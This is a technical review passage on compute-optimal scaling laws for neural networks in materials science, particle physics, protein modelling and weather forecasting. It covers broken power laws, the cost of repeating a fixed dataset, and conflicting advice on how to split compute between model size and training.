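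The exponents for EquiformerV2 also cannot be used directly in the allocation formula. Together they imply that loss falls as $C^{-0.15}$ along the frontier, but Trikha and colleagues measured $C^{-0.34}$. They varied data and model size one at a time. When model size is fixed, part of the loss comes from the size term and does not fall with more data, so the measured slope is shallower than the true β. Fixing data lowers the measured α in the same way. Fitting a surface over both variables separates the two terms and avoids this error.

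Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, found that no single power law fit their results, even when they varied both quantities. They trained networks to predict how metals respond to light at different frequencies, using a dataset of 201,361 metals and models with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each model trained for 500 epochs.

With the model size fixed at about 10 million parameters, loss fell as the amount of data to the power 0.15 to 0.18 at first. After 27,000 to 52,000 materials, depending on the design, the exponent rose to about 0.4. A law with such a change of slope is called a broken scaling law, and Großmann and colleagues fitted it with

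$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\beta_2}\left(1+\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\beta_1-\beta_2}$$

where $D_c$ is the amount of data at the break. When D is much smaller than $D_c$, the formula reduces to a power law with exponent $\beta_1$, and when D is much larger, the exponent is $\beta_2$. Their explanation is that a small dataset teaches the network only broad trends, while a larger one contains enough variety to teach it the finer features of each spectrum.

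They then varied both model size and the amount of data to check whether the break came from using models too large for the data. Models of about a million parameters followed a simple power law in data, while larger ones still showed the break. A design that considers three atoms at a time had a steeper second slope than one that considers pairs (0.46 against 0.37), but nearly the same exponent for model size. More geometric detail therefore improved only the data exponent in this task, whereas it improved both exponents in the molecular study.

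A broken law removes the single allocation exponent. For any smooth loss, the best split at a fixed budget is the point where

$$\frac{\partial \ln L}{\partial \ln N} = \frac{\partial \ln L}{\partial \ln D}$$

This is the general form of the earlier condition for the best split. With two plain power laws, the best size has the same exponent at all budgets, but with a break it follows one power law at small budgets and another at large ones, with a bend in between.

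The three-atom design has a size exponent of 0.33 and a data exponent that rises from 0.16 well below the break to 0.46 well above it. Its allocation exponent is therefore 0.16/(0.33 + 0.16), or 0.33, in the lower region, so most new compute should go into data. In the upper region it is 0.46/(0.33 + 0.46), or 0.58, so the larger share should go into the model. If a laboratory measured an allocation exponent of 0.33 on small runs and applied it to a thousandfold increase in compute above the break, its model would be about six times too small. A single fit across both regions would give an intermediate exponent that is wrong for both.

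Even the second exponent holds only up to about 10 million parameters, beyond which enlarging the model helped much less at every dataset size. Computing the correct answers for the 201,361 metals took about 2.3 million processor-hours, or 11 per metal, while training all the models in the study took 8,100 GPU-hours. The compute needed to produce the data is the same for any network size, like the simulator's compute for game-playing agents, so including it in the budget favours a larger network than the training FLOPs alone would justify.

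## Reusing a fixed dataset

The Chinchilla analysis assumes fresh data at every step, which few fields outside language modelling can supply. Physicists can in principle simulate unlimited particle collisions, but *How to scale your HEP ML models* reports that processor time and storage limit them in practice, and that most public jet datasets are small enough that researchers train on them repeatedly. Biologists can train only on known protein sequences. Text can also run short in some languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtering one web collection leaves around 100 million tokens in Basque or Slovenian.

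A growing compute budget quickly uses up a fixed dataset. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of U tokens suits a model with U/20 parameters, and one pass over the data takes 6 × (U/20) × U, or 0.3U², FLOPs. For 100 million tokens that is only $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs. A laboratory with more compute has to enlarge the model, repeat the data, or both.

### What a repeated pass is worth

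Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of which went over their data hundreds of times. They kept the Chinchilla loss formula but replaced the training data seen with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Here R is the number of passes after the first, and $R^*$ is a constant that they fitted at about 15.

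The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is $1-\delta$, E passes are worth $[1-(1-\delta)^E]/\delta$ fresh ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the exponential form as an approximation to this sum, with $R^* = (1-\delta)/\delta$. An $R^*$ of 15 therefore means that each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one. By the exponential formula, 4 passes are then worth 3.7 fresh ones, 16 are worth 10.5 and 64 are worth 15.8, and the total never exceeds 16.

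The measurements agreed for small numbers of passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

Muennighoff and colleagues used a similar formula for surplus parameters, in which parameters beyond the best single-pass size gradually lose value. In their fit, these parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so most extra compute should go into more passes. To test this, they trained a model on 25 billion unique tokens with $9.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. It had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law prescribes and reached a lower loss than a model of the prescribed size.

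Under this law, repeating data can stop helping but never hurts. Real models did worse. When one trained for 44 passes over its data, its loss began to rise partway through and ended much higher than the formula predicted.

### When another pass does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm directly. They trained hundreds of language models of up to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They then compared each loss with the Chinchilla formula's prediction when repeated tokens count as fresh. The gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was wider for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest of their formulas for it adds one term:

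$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

D counts every token processed, including repeats, so repeated tokens still help. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, and P is a fitted constant.

This term changes how to divide a budget. With C fixed, R equals $C/(6NU) - 1$, and the penalty becomes

$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U} = P\left(\frac{C}{6U^2} - \frac{N}{U}\right)$$

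The first part is the same for every split, and the second reduces the penalty as the model grows. A larger model overfits more in each pass but can afford fewer passes, and the second effect wins. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\beta B}{D^\beta} = \frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} + P\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Without P, this is the familiar condition, under which model size and training data grow together. P makes the right-hand side fall at first as the model grows and then rise, at which point D has to shrink. Past a certain budget, the best model therefore keeps getting larger but makes fewer passes over the dataset. Lovelace and colleagues found this reversal with their most detailed formula, which has four constants in the penalty.

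They tested it by training the models that each law prescribes. The table gives results for two combinations of data and compute. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law followed | 250 million tokens, $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs | Perplexity | 500 million tokens, $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh | 280 million parameters, 12 passes | 25.3 | 700 million parameters, 10 passes | 20.4 |
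| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million, 7 passes | 23.9 | 950 million, 7 passes | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes | 22.9 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 17.7 |

The 2.2-billion-parameter model is more than twice the size of any model used in the fit, so its result tests the extrapolation. In a third test, with 500 million tokens and half the compute, the last two laws differed by less than 1%.

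Muennighoff and colleagues gave the opposite advice in 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict to the earlier study's starting constants, which came from the Chinchilla runs and explained only 71% of the variation in the study's own single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99%, and with them surplus parameters no longer lost value at any meaningful rate.

The smaller model did win the 2023 trial, possibly because that trial had less surplus compute. The penalty depends on $C/U^2$, which was about 15 in that trial and 40 to 80 in the three newer tests. A budget of $15U^2$ may have been too small to reach the point where the best number of passes starts to fall.

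Training settings also move that point. Weight decay discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Raising it tenfold cut P by about 70% but increased the loss of models that read their data only once. With 250 million tokens, the formulas give a break-even budget of about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, perplexity was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the weaker setting. A laboratory that tunes weight decay on single-pass runs and keeps the value for repeated data will therefore overstate how much repetition hurts.

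### Repeated jets

Lovelace and colleagues modelled the loss at the end of training, but a laboratory can also use early stopping, which keeps the model from the best point in the run. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search for documents, argues that the lowest loss in a run is a better target for a scaling law than the whole loss curve because the lowest loss varies much less with the hyperparameters.

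*Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* reports the effect of training repeatedly on the same jets. On a given dataset, all models large enough to overfit reached about the same best loss. That loss fell as the number of unique jets grew, with about the same exponent β as for fresh data, and repetition changed only the constant B. Repeating jets therefore had an effect like multiplying the dataset size by a limited factor.

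*How to scale your HEP ML models* went further and fitted a law for every combination of model size, unique jets and passes. The researchers start from their single-pass loss law, which had given an allocation exponent near one half, and replace the number of passes, n, with the number of fresh passes they are worth, $n_{\text{eff}}$. They then add a penalty:

$$L(N,U,n) = L(N,\,U n_{\text{eff}}) + \delta\left(\ln\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}\right)^{p}$$

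$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1 + \left(R^{-s} + R_{\text{crit}}^{-s}\right)^{-1/s}$$

R is again the number of passes after the first, so n = R + 1. $R_{\text{crit}}$ is the maximum number of fresh passes that the repeats can count for, and $n_{\text{crit}} = R_{\text{crit}} + 1$ is the limit including the first pass. The constants δ, p and s come from the fit. When R is far below $R_{\text{crit}}$, the second term is close to R, so a repeated pass counts for almost as much as a fresh one. When R is far above $R_{\text{crit}}$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $n_{\text{crit}}$ and further passes only increase the penalty. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows slowly, with the logarithm of n.

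The limit itself depends on how large the model is for its data:

$$n_{\text{crit}} \approx 4\left[1 + \left(\frac{N_U}{N}\right)^{0.89}\right]$$

where $N_U$ is about half a million parameters for every million unique jets. A model much larger than $N_U$ can use about 4 passes, and a much smaller one can use many more.

For a model with 31.5 million parameters, the formula gives a limit of about 5 passes on 10 million jets and about 50 on a billion. The best training lengths in the experiments were 5 and 17 passes, respectively. The best length on a billion jets is well below the limit because the penalty starts early, as $n_{\text{eff}}$ gradually falls behind n, and each extra pass brings a smaller gain.

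The training loss shows when to stop. For a model of a given size, the single-pass law gives the lowest training loss reachable by learning from fresh jets. A model can get below that limit only by memorising, and the loss on new jets began to rise at about the point where the training loss crossed it. In the best runs, the training loss reached the limit just as the learning-rate schedule ended, so early stopping hardly mattered. In longer runs, it crossed the limit while the learning rate was still high, so early stopping kept a model that was only partly trained.

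With a fixed set of jets, the best way to use a growing compute budget changes in three stages. At first, repeated jets are nearly as good as fresh ones, and the best split between model size and training time stays close to the single-pass one. Once the number of passes reaches $n_{\text{crit}}$, the second stage begins. Extra compute goes into parameters, and the best model becomes larger and makes fewer passes, as Lovelace and colleagues found for text. The loss barely improves during this stage, while compute grows about tenfold, because enlarging the model lowers the size term but also lowers $n_{\text{crit}}$, which makes the repeated jets less useful, and the two effects nearly cancel. In the third stage, the loss falls again, to a plateau that only new data could lower.

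The flat stretch is the least certain part. The law fits the runs almost as well with an exponent of 0.8 (typical error 0.36%) or 1.2 (0.40%) as with 0.89 (0.35%). A large enough exponent would turn the flat stretch into a hump, where it is best to leave extra compute unused until there is enough to train a much larger model. The runs also all used the same weight decay, so a stronger setting might move the whole pattern.

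Reaching a given loss takes more training compute with repeated data than with newly simulated data. One 86-million-parameter model in the ATLAS study *Carpe Datum* made several passes over the 7.7 billion jets. Its loss lies above the single-pass frontier, so a well-sized model could have matched it with less compute, given enough new jets.

### Two ways to train on proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds, so a model can read it as text with a 20-letter alphabet. A next-token model predicts each amino acid from those before it, as most language models do, and can generate new proteins. A masked model predicts hidden amino acids, often 15% of the chain, from those on both sides. It cannot easily generate proteins, but its internal representations are useful for predicting a protein's structure or function.

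UniRef50, the standard protein collection, keeps one sequence from each group of similar ones. It holds about 64 million proteins, or 20 billion amino acids. By the 0.3U² estimate, a compute-optimal run of about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs would use all of them once. The best ratio for proteins may not be 20 tokens per parameter, but ESM-2, a widely used masked model with 3 billion parameters, took $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs to train, about 140 times as many.

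Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained masked models of 5 million to 650 million parameters on UniRef50 without repeating any of the data. Using the envelope method, they found that the best model size grew as $C^{0.27}$ and the amount of data as $C^{0.71}$. But models of every size stalled at a loss of about 2.4, compared with 3.0 for guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids. Because all the curves end at the same height, the envelope mostly shows which model gets there first, and the exponents don't describe the usual trade-off between model size and data. Serrano and colleagues call their fits uninformative.

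They then fitted the model size that would reach the plateau soonest and got about 50 billion parameters at $10^{17}$ FLOPs. This can't be right, because at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, a model that large could process only about 330,000 amino acids, or roughly a thousand proteins, with that budget.

The larger study, *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first trained models of 150 million and 3 billion parameters for about 13 passes over a version of UniRef50. With next-token training, the larger model gained less and less. With masked training, it overfitted severely, which is surprising because a masked model gets a different set of hidden amino acids on every pass. The paper's explanation is that access to both sides of a gap makes a protein easier to memorise.

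To get more fresh data, they added proteins from genetic material that other scientists had sequenced directly from environmental samples such as seawater. This brought the total to 939 million sequences and 194 billion amino acids. They trained about 260 models on this set to draw isoFLOP profiles at seven budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

| Study | Training | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
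| Serrano and colleagues | Masked | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Masked | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Next-token | 0.58 | 0.42 |

With ten times the compute, a next-token model should be about four times larger, while a masked model should be six times larger and train on only 1.7 times the data. The next-token exponent is close to those for text. The masked exponent, 0.78, is less certain because Cheng and colleagues left out any run that would need more than 200 billion tokens. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, that excludes every model below about 830 million parameters. Their fitted best size for masked models at that budget is 1.2 billion, so they had few runs with models smaller than the optimum. The embedding table, which misled Kaplan and colleagues, doesn't matter here because the 20-letter protein alphabet makes it tiny.

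At the compute used to train ESM-2, the scaling law for masked training prescribes 10.7 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, whereas ESM-2 has 3 billion parameters and saw a trillion tokens. A model trained to that prescription did better than ESM-2 on seven of eight tasks, though often by little. It scored 0.72 against 0.69 on sorting proteins into structural families, and the two tied at 0.91 on predicting which amino acids touch each other. The new model also learned from more varied proteins, so the gains can't all be attributed to the different split between parameters and tokens.

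A fairer test compared the 10.7-billion-parameter model, after about 1.4 passes, with a 2.8-billion-parameter one that used the same compute for about five passes. The two models' perplexities on proteins unlike those in training were nearly equal, at 10.2 and 10.3, and Cheng and colleagues suggest the smaller model because it is easier to use. Their next-token test shows even less about how to divide compute between model size and training time. It compared a 7.2-billion-parameter model with an older 6.4-billion-parameter one, ProGen2-xlarge, and that difference in size is far too small to explain the clear improvement in the proteins the larger model generated.

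### Why larger protein models stop helping

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view, that protein models are still undertrained even far past the optimum for text and would benefit substantially from further scaling. It cites the fact that their loss keeps falling along a power law. That may well hold while there are new proteins to train on, but most recent studies have found one of two obstacles.

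The size of a fixed dataset can limit the gains from a larger model. *ProteomeLM* is a model of proteomes, the full sets of proteins that organisms make. Its developers trained it on 160 million proteins from 31,000 proteomes in 210 passes. The loss followed a scaling law from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, but a version with 328 million did no better, and sometimes worse. Changing the largest model's shape made no difference early in training, so the developers attributed the result to overfitting.

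Paired antibody sequences are scarcer still, because few laboratories have sequenced an antibody's two chains together. Shafiei Neyestanak, Burbach and colleagues (2025), in *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models*, trained masked models of five sizes on about 400,000, 800,000 and 1.6 million pairs. They replaced isoFLOP profiles with "FixedData profiles", which hold the number of unique pairs constant and let each model train until it starts to overfit. With 1.6 million pairs, the best size was about 152 million parameters. A 650-million-parameter model would need about 5.5 million pairs, roughly twice as many as the main public database holds.

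Those two figures imply that the best model size grows a little faster than the data, as about $U^{1.2}$. This exponent differs from the allocation exponent because compute is unlimited here. The estimate rests on three dataset sizes that span only a factor of four.

The second obstacle is that a lower loss need not make a model more useful. In the antibody study, one reason was that the loss averaged over the whole sequence, which hid much of the difference that matters. Models of every size predicted the parts that vary little between antibodies about equally well. They differed mainly in one highly variable region that is critical to what the antibody binds. On a test of which virus an antibody targets, the 350-million-parameter model beat the 150-million-parameter one, which was the best choice judging by loss, and the 650-million-parameter model did no better than the 350-million one.

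Performance also scales unpredictably on many tasks in ordinary language modelling. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis in which performance scaled predictably on only 39% of 46 tasks.

Among published protein models, more parameters and training compute don't reliably give better results. *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) tested several masked models on predicting proteins' structure and location in the cell. The 350-million-parameter version of AMPLIFY was only modestly better than the 120-million one, despite nearly three times the training compute. A 150-million-parameter ESM-2 model usually beat both, with less compute than either. Martínez and colleagues suspect that its training data and masking method were better. None of these comparisons varied size and data separately, so they provide little evidence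 about the best way to divide compute between the two, but they do suggest that at this scale the choice of training proteins can matter more than the number of parameters.

Another possibility is that single amino acids are a poor prediction target. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues, 2026) replaced the 20-letter alphabet with 4,096 learned symbols, each of which also reflects the surrounding sequence. For next-token models, loss then fell with compute as $C^{-0.038}$ instead of $C^{-0.020}$, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 8% rather than 5%. These exponents don't show what model size to use, and the losses are hard to compare because the two models predict different symbols. The generated proteins are better evidence, since the new alphabet cut the share of highly repetitive sequences, a common failure of next-token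 models, by 54%. However, the symbols came from an ESM-2 model that had already learned from millions of proteins, so part of the gain may come from using the same data twice.

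## Weather models, where two studies disagree

Weather forecasters have only one record of the past atmosphere to train on, so, like protein researchers, they soon have to choose between reusing data and enlarging the model. Two groups measured how best to split compute between model size and training, and gave different advice. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, recommend spending extra compute mainly on longer training, and making networks wide rather than deep. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, found that model size should grow slightly faster than training data, and slightly preferred deeper networks.

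### The task and the shared record

An AI weather model takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. For a ten-day forecast, it does this 40 times, using each prediction as the next input. Subramanian and colleagues describe the atmosphere on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, a quarter of a degree apart. Each point has 71 values, including wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential (a measure of how high up a given air pressure occurs) at 13 levels, plus six others such as surface pressure. The loss is the average squared error after scaling each variable by its usual spread, and it is smooth enough for scaling laws.

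Nearly everyone trains weather models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. According to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), ERA5 gives hourly estimates of the global atmosphere from 1940 to the present. Subramanian and colleagues used around 350,000 hourly snapshots and trained on the roughly 333,000 from 1979 to 2016. Yu and colleagues took one snapshot every six hours from 1979 to 2020, about 61,000 in total.

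The snapshots are few but very large. Subramanian and colleagues' transformer cuts each one into 64,800 patches, so the training budget for a model with N parameters that processes D snapshots is about

$$C \approx 6 \times 64{,}800 \times ND$$

### Five existing models, retrained alike

Yu and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, retrained five published designs with the same variables, grid, data and validation loss, using more than 430,000 GPU-hours. Each design kept its own training loss and ran at a constant learning rate. The table gives the range of model sizes they trained, the exponent β with which loss fell as a model of fixed size processed more data, and the speed each design reached in training, as a share of the GPU's peak.

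| Model | Design | Parameters | β | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer with local attention | 10 to 365 million | 0.51 | 37.2% |
| AIFS | Transformer on a graph | 23 to 252 million | 0.46 | 1.70% |
| Pangu | Transformer with local attention | 259 to 798 million | 0.43 | 0.33% |
| GraphCast | Graph neural network | 0.4 to 34 million | 0.36 | 1.03% |
| SFNO | Fourier transforms on a sphere | 4 to 515 million | 0.34 | 0.022% |

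Aurora's loss fell by a factor of up to 3.2 with ten times the data. GraphCast had the lowest loss of the five models for a given number of parameters. It also had the lowest loss early in training, but Aurora later overtook it.

The isoFLOP profiles were less tidy. Yu and colleagues plotted loss against the amount of data at each compute budget, so large models trained briefly are on the left of each curve and small models trained for longer are on the right. Aurora and SFNO had visible minima, but most of their points lay to the left of them. The GraphCast and AIFS curves showed little except the left side. Pangu's loss depended almost entirely on the amount of data. Aurora could not be made any smaller because its narrowest version already had a width of 64, the size of a single attention head.

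Yu and colleagues conclude from this that extra compute should go into more training before larger models. A half-valley shows that most of the models they tried were too large for their budgets, but it is much weaker evidence of how the best size changes as the budget grows. They report no allocation exponents.

At the speeds in the table, the same number of FLOPs takes GraphCast about 36 times as long as Aurora, which matters to anyone who pays for GPUs by the hour. GraphCast passes messages along a graph and spends most of its time moving data through memory, while Aurora mostly multiplies dense matrices, which GPUs do well. Slow data loading held back Pangu and SFNO. With synthetic data, they reached about 3.4% and 1% of peak.

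GraphCast's efficiency per parameter also does not mean that it uses little compute. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that one forward pass through its 36 million parameters takes $3.0 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. By the formula above, their own 204-million-parameter transformer needs about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$. Even when trained with only $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, this transformer forecast about as well as GraphCast, which took roughly $10^{21}$. It used about 17 times fewer FLOPs but trained about 110 times faster, in six hours instead of four weeks, on the same number of chips of a similar generation.

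### One training run for many budgets

Subramanian and colleagues used a plain Swin transformer, in which each patch attends only to others in a local window, and left out most of the features that weather modellers usually add. They wanted to measure the effect of scale separately from that of a specialised design.

Ordinary isoFLOP profiles need a separate run for every point. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this with cooldowns. They train a model at a constant learning rate, and as it approaches a target budget, they save a copy and lower the learning rate to zero over the last 5% of the steps. The result counts as a finished run. They then return to the saved copy and continue training at the full learning rate towards the next budget.

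Training one model separately for 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 steps would take 54,000 steps. With cooldowns it takes 25,500, because the two earlier cooldowns add only 600 and 900 steps to the 24,000-step run. Unlike the envelope method, cooldowns never rely on half-finished runs.

They checked the method on a 115-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate separately for each schedule. Cooldowns beat the usual cosine schedule at every learning rate and training length they tried. The best loss at 12,000 steps was 0.0082 with a cooldown and 0.0090 with cosine, and at 24,000 steps it was 0.0071 and 0.0074. Cooldowns longer than 5% brought little further gain.

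The cooldown can also adapt a model to a particular use without repeating the main training. Training the model to predict four steps in a row during the cooldown reduces its errors over longer forecasts, and using a loss that rewards realistic fine detail makes its forecasts sharper. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the scaling analysis with cooldowns that gave more weight to some variables, the allocation exponent for model size changed only from 0.584 to 0.589.

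They trained 15 models of 0.7 million to 457 million parameters and cooled them down at 57 points, for budgets from $6 \times 10^{16}$ to $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. All this took about 4,000 GPU-hours, a hundredth of what the ETH study used. The fitted optimum was

$$N^* \propto C^{0.584}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.431}$$

so a tenfold budget calls for a model 3.8 times larger and 2.7 times as many snapshots. The loss of the best models fell as $C^{-0.217}$. The parabolas fitted less well at the two largest budgets, where the valleys were flatter, so the optimum is least certain at the end nearest to the extrapolation.

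The allocation coefficient is far from the one for language. At the largest fitted budget, the law gives an optimal size of about 150 million parameters, trained on roughly 450 patches per parameter, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for text. Weather patches and text tokens are different units, so the ratio mainly shows that the language figure does not carry over to weather models.

### Two models beyond the fitted range

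Subramanian and colleagues then tested the law by training two models of about the sizes it prescribed, with 5 and 37.5 times the largest compute budget used to fit it.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs | $2.25 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs |
| Model size | 385 million | 1.24 billion |
| Passes over the data | About 6 | About 14 |
| Loss implied by the law | About 0.0041 | About 0.0027 |
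| Validation loss reached | About 0.005 | About 0.005 |

The implied losses are extrapolated from a measured loss of 0.0068 at $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs using the fitted exponent. Both models missed their implied losses, the larger one by nearly a factor of two. The larger model used 7.5 times as much compute as the smaller one, but its loss was barely lower. Training it took about 5,000 GPU-hours, more than all the runs used to fit the scaling law combined.

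The most likely cause is overfitting. In the models used for the fit, training loss and validation loss stayed close together. In the two test models, training loss came close to the predicted value, but validation loss levelled off. Stronger dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorising, narrowed the gap in the 1.24-billion-parameter model, but its validation loss still levelled off near 0.006. Subramanian and colleagues stopped that run after about 120,000 steps, compared with 288,000 for the original, and they do not rule out that more tuning would help.

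Other evidence suggests it might. In *Otter Weather*, Diaconu, Markou and colleagues (2026) trained a similar type of network on ERA5 at a coarser resolution and found that dropout and strong weight decay brought the largest gains of anything they tested. They used a weight decay of 0.15, while Subramanian and colleagues used 0.0001 in the runs used to derive the law.

The test also can't show whether the law failed because it chose the wrong model size or because the weather record is too short. The law treats a repeated snapshot like a new one, and the test tried only the model size it chose for each budget. For text and jets, once a limited dataset has been repeated enough, a larger model trained for fewer passes works best. A model of 2 or 3 billion parameters might therefore have done better with the same $2.25 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The record would still have limited it, since the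 law prescribed about 4.6 million snapshots and the training set had 333,000. Training on every year since 1940 would only double the training set.

Adding data from other sources could help more. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) trained the original Aurora, with 1.3 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of forecasts, reconstructions and climate simulations. Its validation performance improved as they added datasets, especially on extreme values. Performance also improved by about 6% for every tenfold increase in model size, but they did not look for the best split between model size and training time at a fixed compute budget.

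Finer resolution is another source of training data. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses only 17 days of simulated weather, but at 4.9-kilometre resolution and in ten-minute steps. Weather hardly travels in ten minutes, so the model can train on separate tiles about 576 kilometres across. Each global snapshot holds about 1,500 non-overlapping tiles, which gives more than three million examples over the 17 days, though neighbouring tiles will resemble one another. The paper's isoFLOP study found that training on such data takes about ten times as many FLOPs per grid point as coarse models use, so finer data can make use of compute that ERA5 cannot.

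### Why the advice on size differs

Much of the disagreement over size comes from the range of compute. The ETH budgets went up to about $10^{18}$ FLOPs, one-sixtieth of the top of Subramanian and colleagues' range. Their law puts the best size at about 3.5 million parameters for $10^{17}$ FLOPs and about 14 million for $10^{18}$. The smallest models Yu and colleagues trained had 10 million parameters for Aurora, 23 million for AIFS and 259 million for Pangu. If the law holds even roughly for those designs, nearly all of Yu and colleagues' models were too large, which would explain why the experiment showed only the left side of each valley.

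Subramanian and colleagues saw the same thing in their own runs. When they kept only those that had made less than one pass through the training data, many of the valleys lost their right side. The two studies' measurements are therefore compatible at small budgets, and the studies disagree in their advice for larger ones, where only Subramanian and colleagues have data. GraphCast fits this account less well, because its smallest version had just 0.4 million parameters and the right side was still missing. Yu and colleagues suggest that small models had not trained for long enough to converge.

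Architecture matters partly because it affects the parameter count, N. When Yu and colleagues tripled Pangu's width from 96 to 288, N rose only from 259 million to 306 million, although the work in its layers should grow about ninefold. About 250 million of Pangu's parameters evidently do not depend on width, and AIFS has a fixed block of about 23 million. Any scaling law in N is therefore unreliable for these two designs. Embedding tables caused a milder form of the same problem in the early language studies. Subramanian and colleagues left out learned position tables, which grow large at high resolution, for a similar reason.

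Learning-rate tuning probably does not explain the disagreement. Yu and colleagues used one learning rate for every size of a given design, and chose it mainly to keep training stable. Subramanian and colleagues found that small models tolerate rates three times higher than large ones, so Yu's small models may have trained too slowly. If so, better tuning would favour small models even more and widen the gap between the two studies.

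Two choices in Subramanian and colleagues' runs could each shift the exponent slightly. Their 115-million-parameter model did best at the highest learning rate they tested, but they used half that rate for every model above 100 million parameters because the larger ones eventually diverged. They also used the same batch size throughout.

Repeated passes may account for part of the gap between 0.584 and one half. Under the fitted law, the best run makes more than one pass over the data once compute exceeds about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. Beyond that, each repeated snapshot is worth a little less than a fresh one, which shifts the best split towards larger models. A fit restricted to single passes would settle this, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it left too few clear minima to be reliable. The ETH runs also repeat data. Their figures imply about 0.8 gigabytes per example, so the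 100 terabytes at which Aurora overtook GraphCast would be nearly two passes over the six-hourly snapshots.

For a laboratory with less than $10^{18}$ FLOPs, both studies recommend training a small model for a long time. For larger budgets, up to a few times $10^{19}$, the evidence favours increasing both model size and training time, with slightly more of the increase going to model size.

### Wide or deep

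Yu and colleagues compared a wide and a narrow version of each design with nearly the same number of parameters, and the wide version performed better every time. GraphCast and SFNO did well even with a single layer, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that forecasting weather six hours ahead is close to a linear problem.

However, models with equal parameter counts can use different amounts of compute. The narrow AIFS had 16 layers of width 128, and the wide one had four of width 256. Most of AIFS's compute goes into translating between its internal grid and the full one, and that part grows with the square of the width regardless of depth. By the study's operation counts, the wide version takes roughly three times as many FLOPs per forecast, so its better result doesn't show how to divide a fixed compute budget.

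The Aurora comparison is fairer, but its narrow version had 96 layers against 24. Subramanian and colleagues held compute per step roughly constant and varied the shape more gradually:

| Width | Layers | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 5 | 145 million | 0.0086 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 153 million | 0.0075 |
| 768 | 22 | 158 million | 0.0074 |
| 512 | 48 | 152 million | 0.0077 |

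The two middle shapes perform almost equally well, and both extremes do worse. A 96-layer network would probably do worse than a wider one here too. Diaconu and colleagues likewise found that a balanced network beat a wide, shallow one with the same compute. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the difference in compute range may explain the conflicting advice. Narrowness may limit a network most at small scale, and extra depth may help more once the network is wide enough, but they did not test this. The advice to prefer width therefore seems sound for very thin networks and may hold at small budgets, but there is little reason to follow it in other cases.

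### What a single loss hides

All these laws describe the loss averaged over dozens of variables, six hours ahead. Subramanian and colleagues also fitted a separate law to each variable. With more compute, the loss fell fastest for pressure and geopotential, with exponents of −0.39 to −0.43, compared with about −0.25 for wind and temperature and about −0.20 for moisture. Ten times the compute removes about 60% of the loss for geopotential but only 37% for moisture. The ranking of designs also depends on the variable. Yu and colleagues found that, near the ground, Aurora predicted wind best and GraphCast predicted temperature best.

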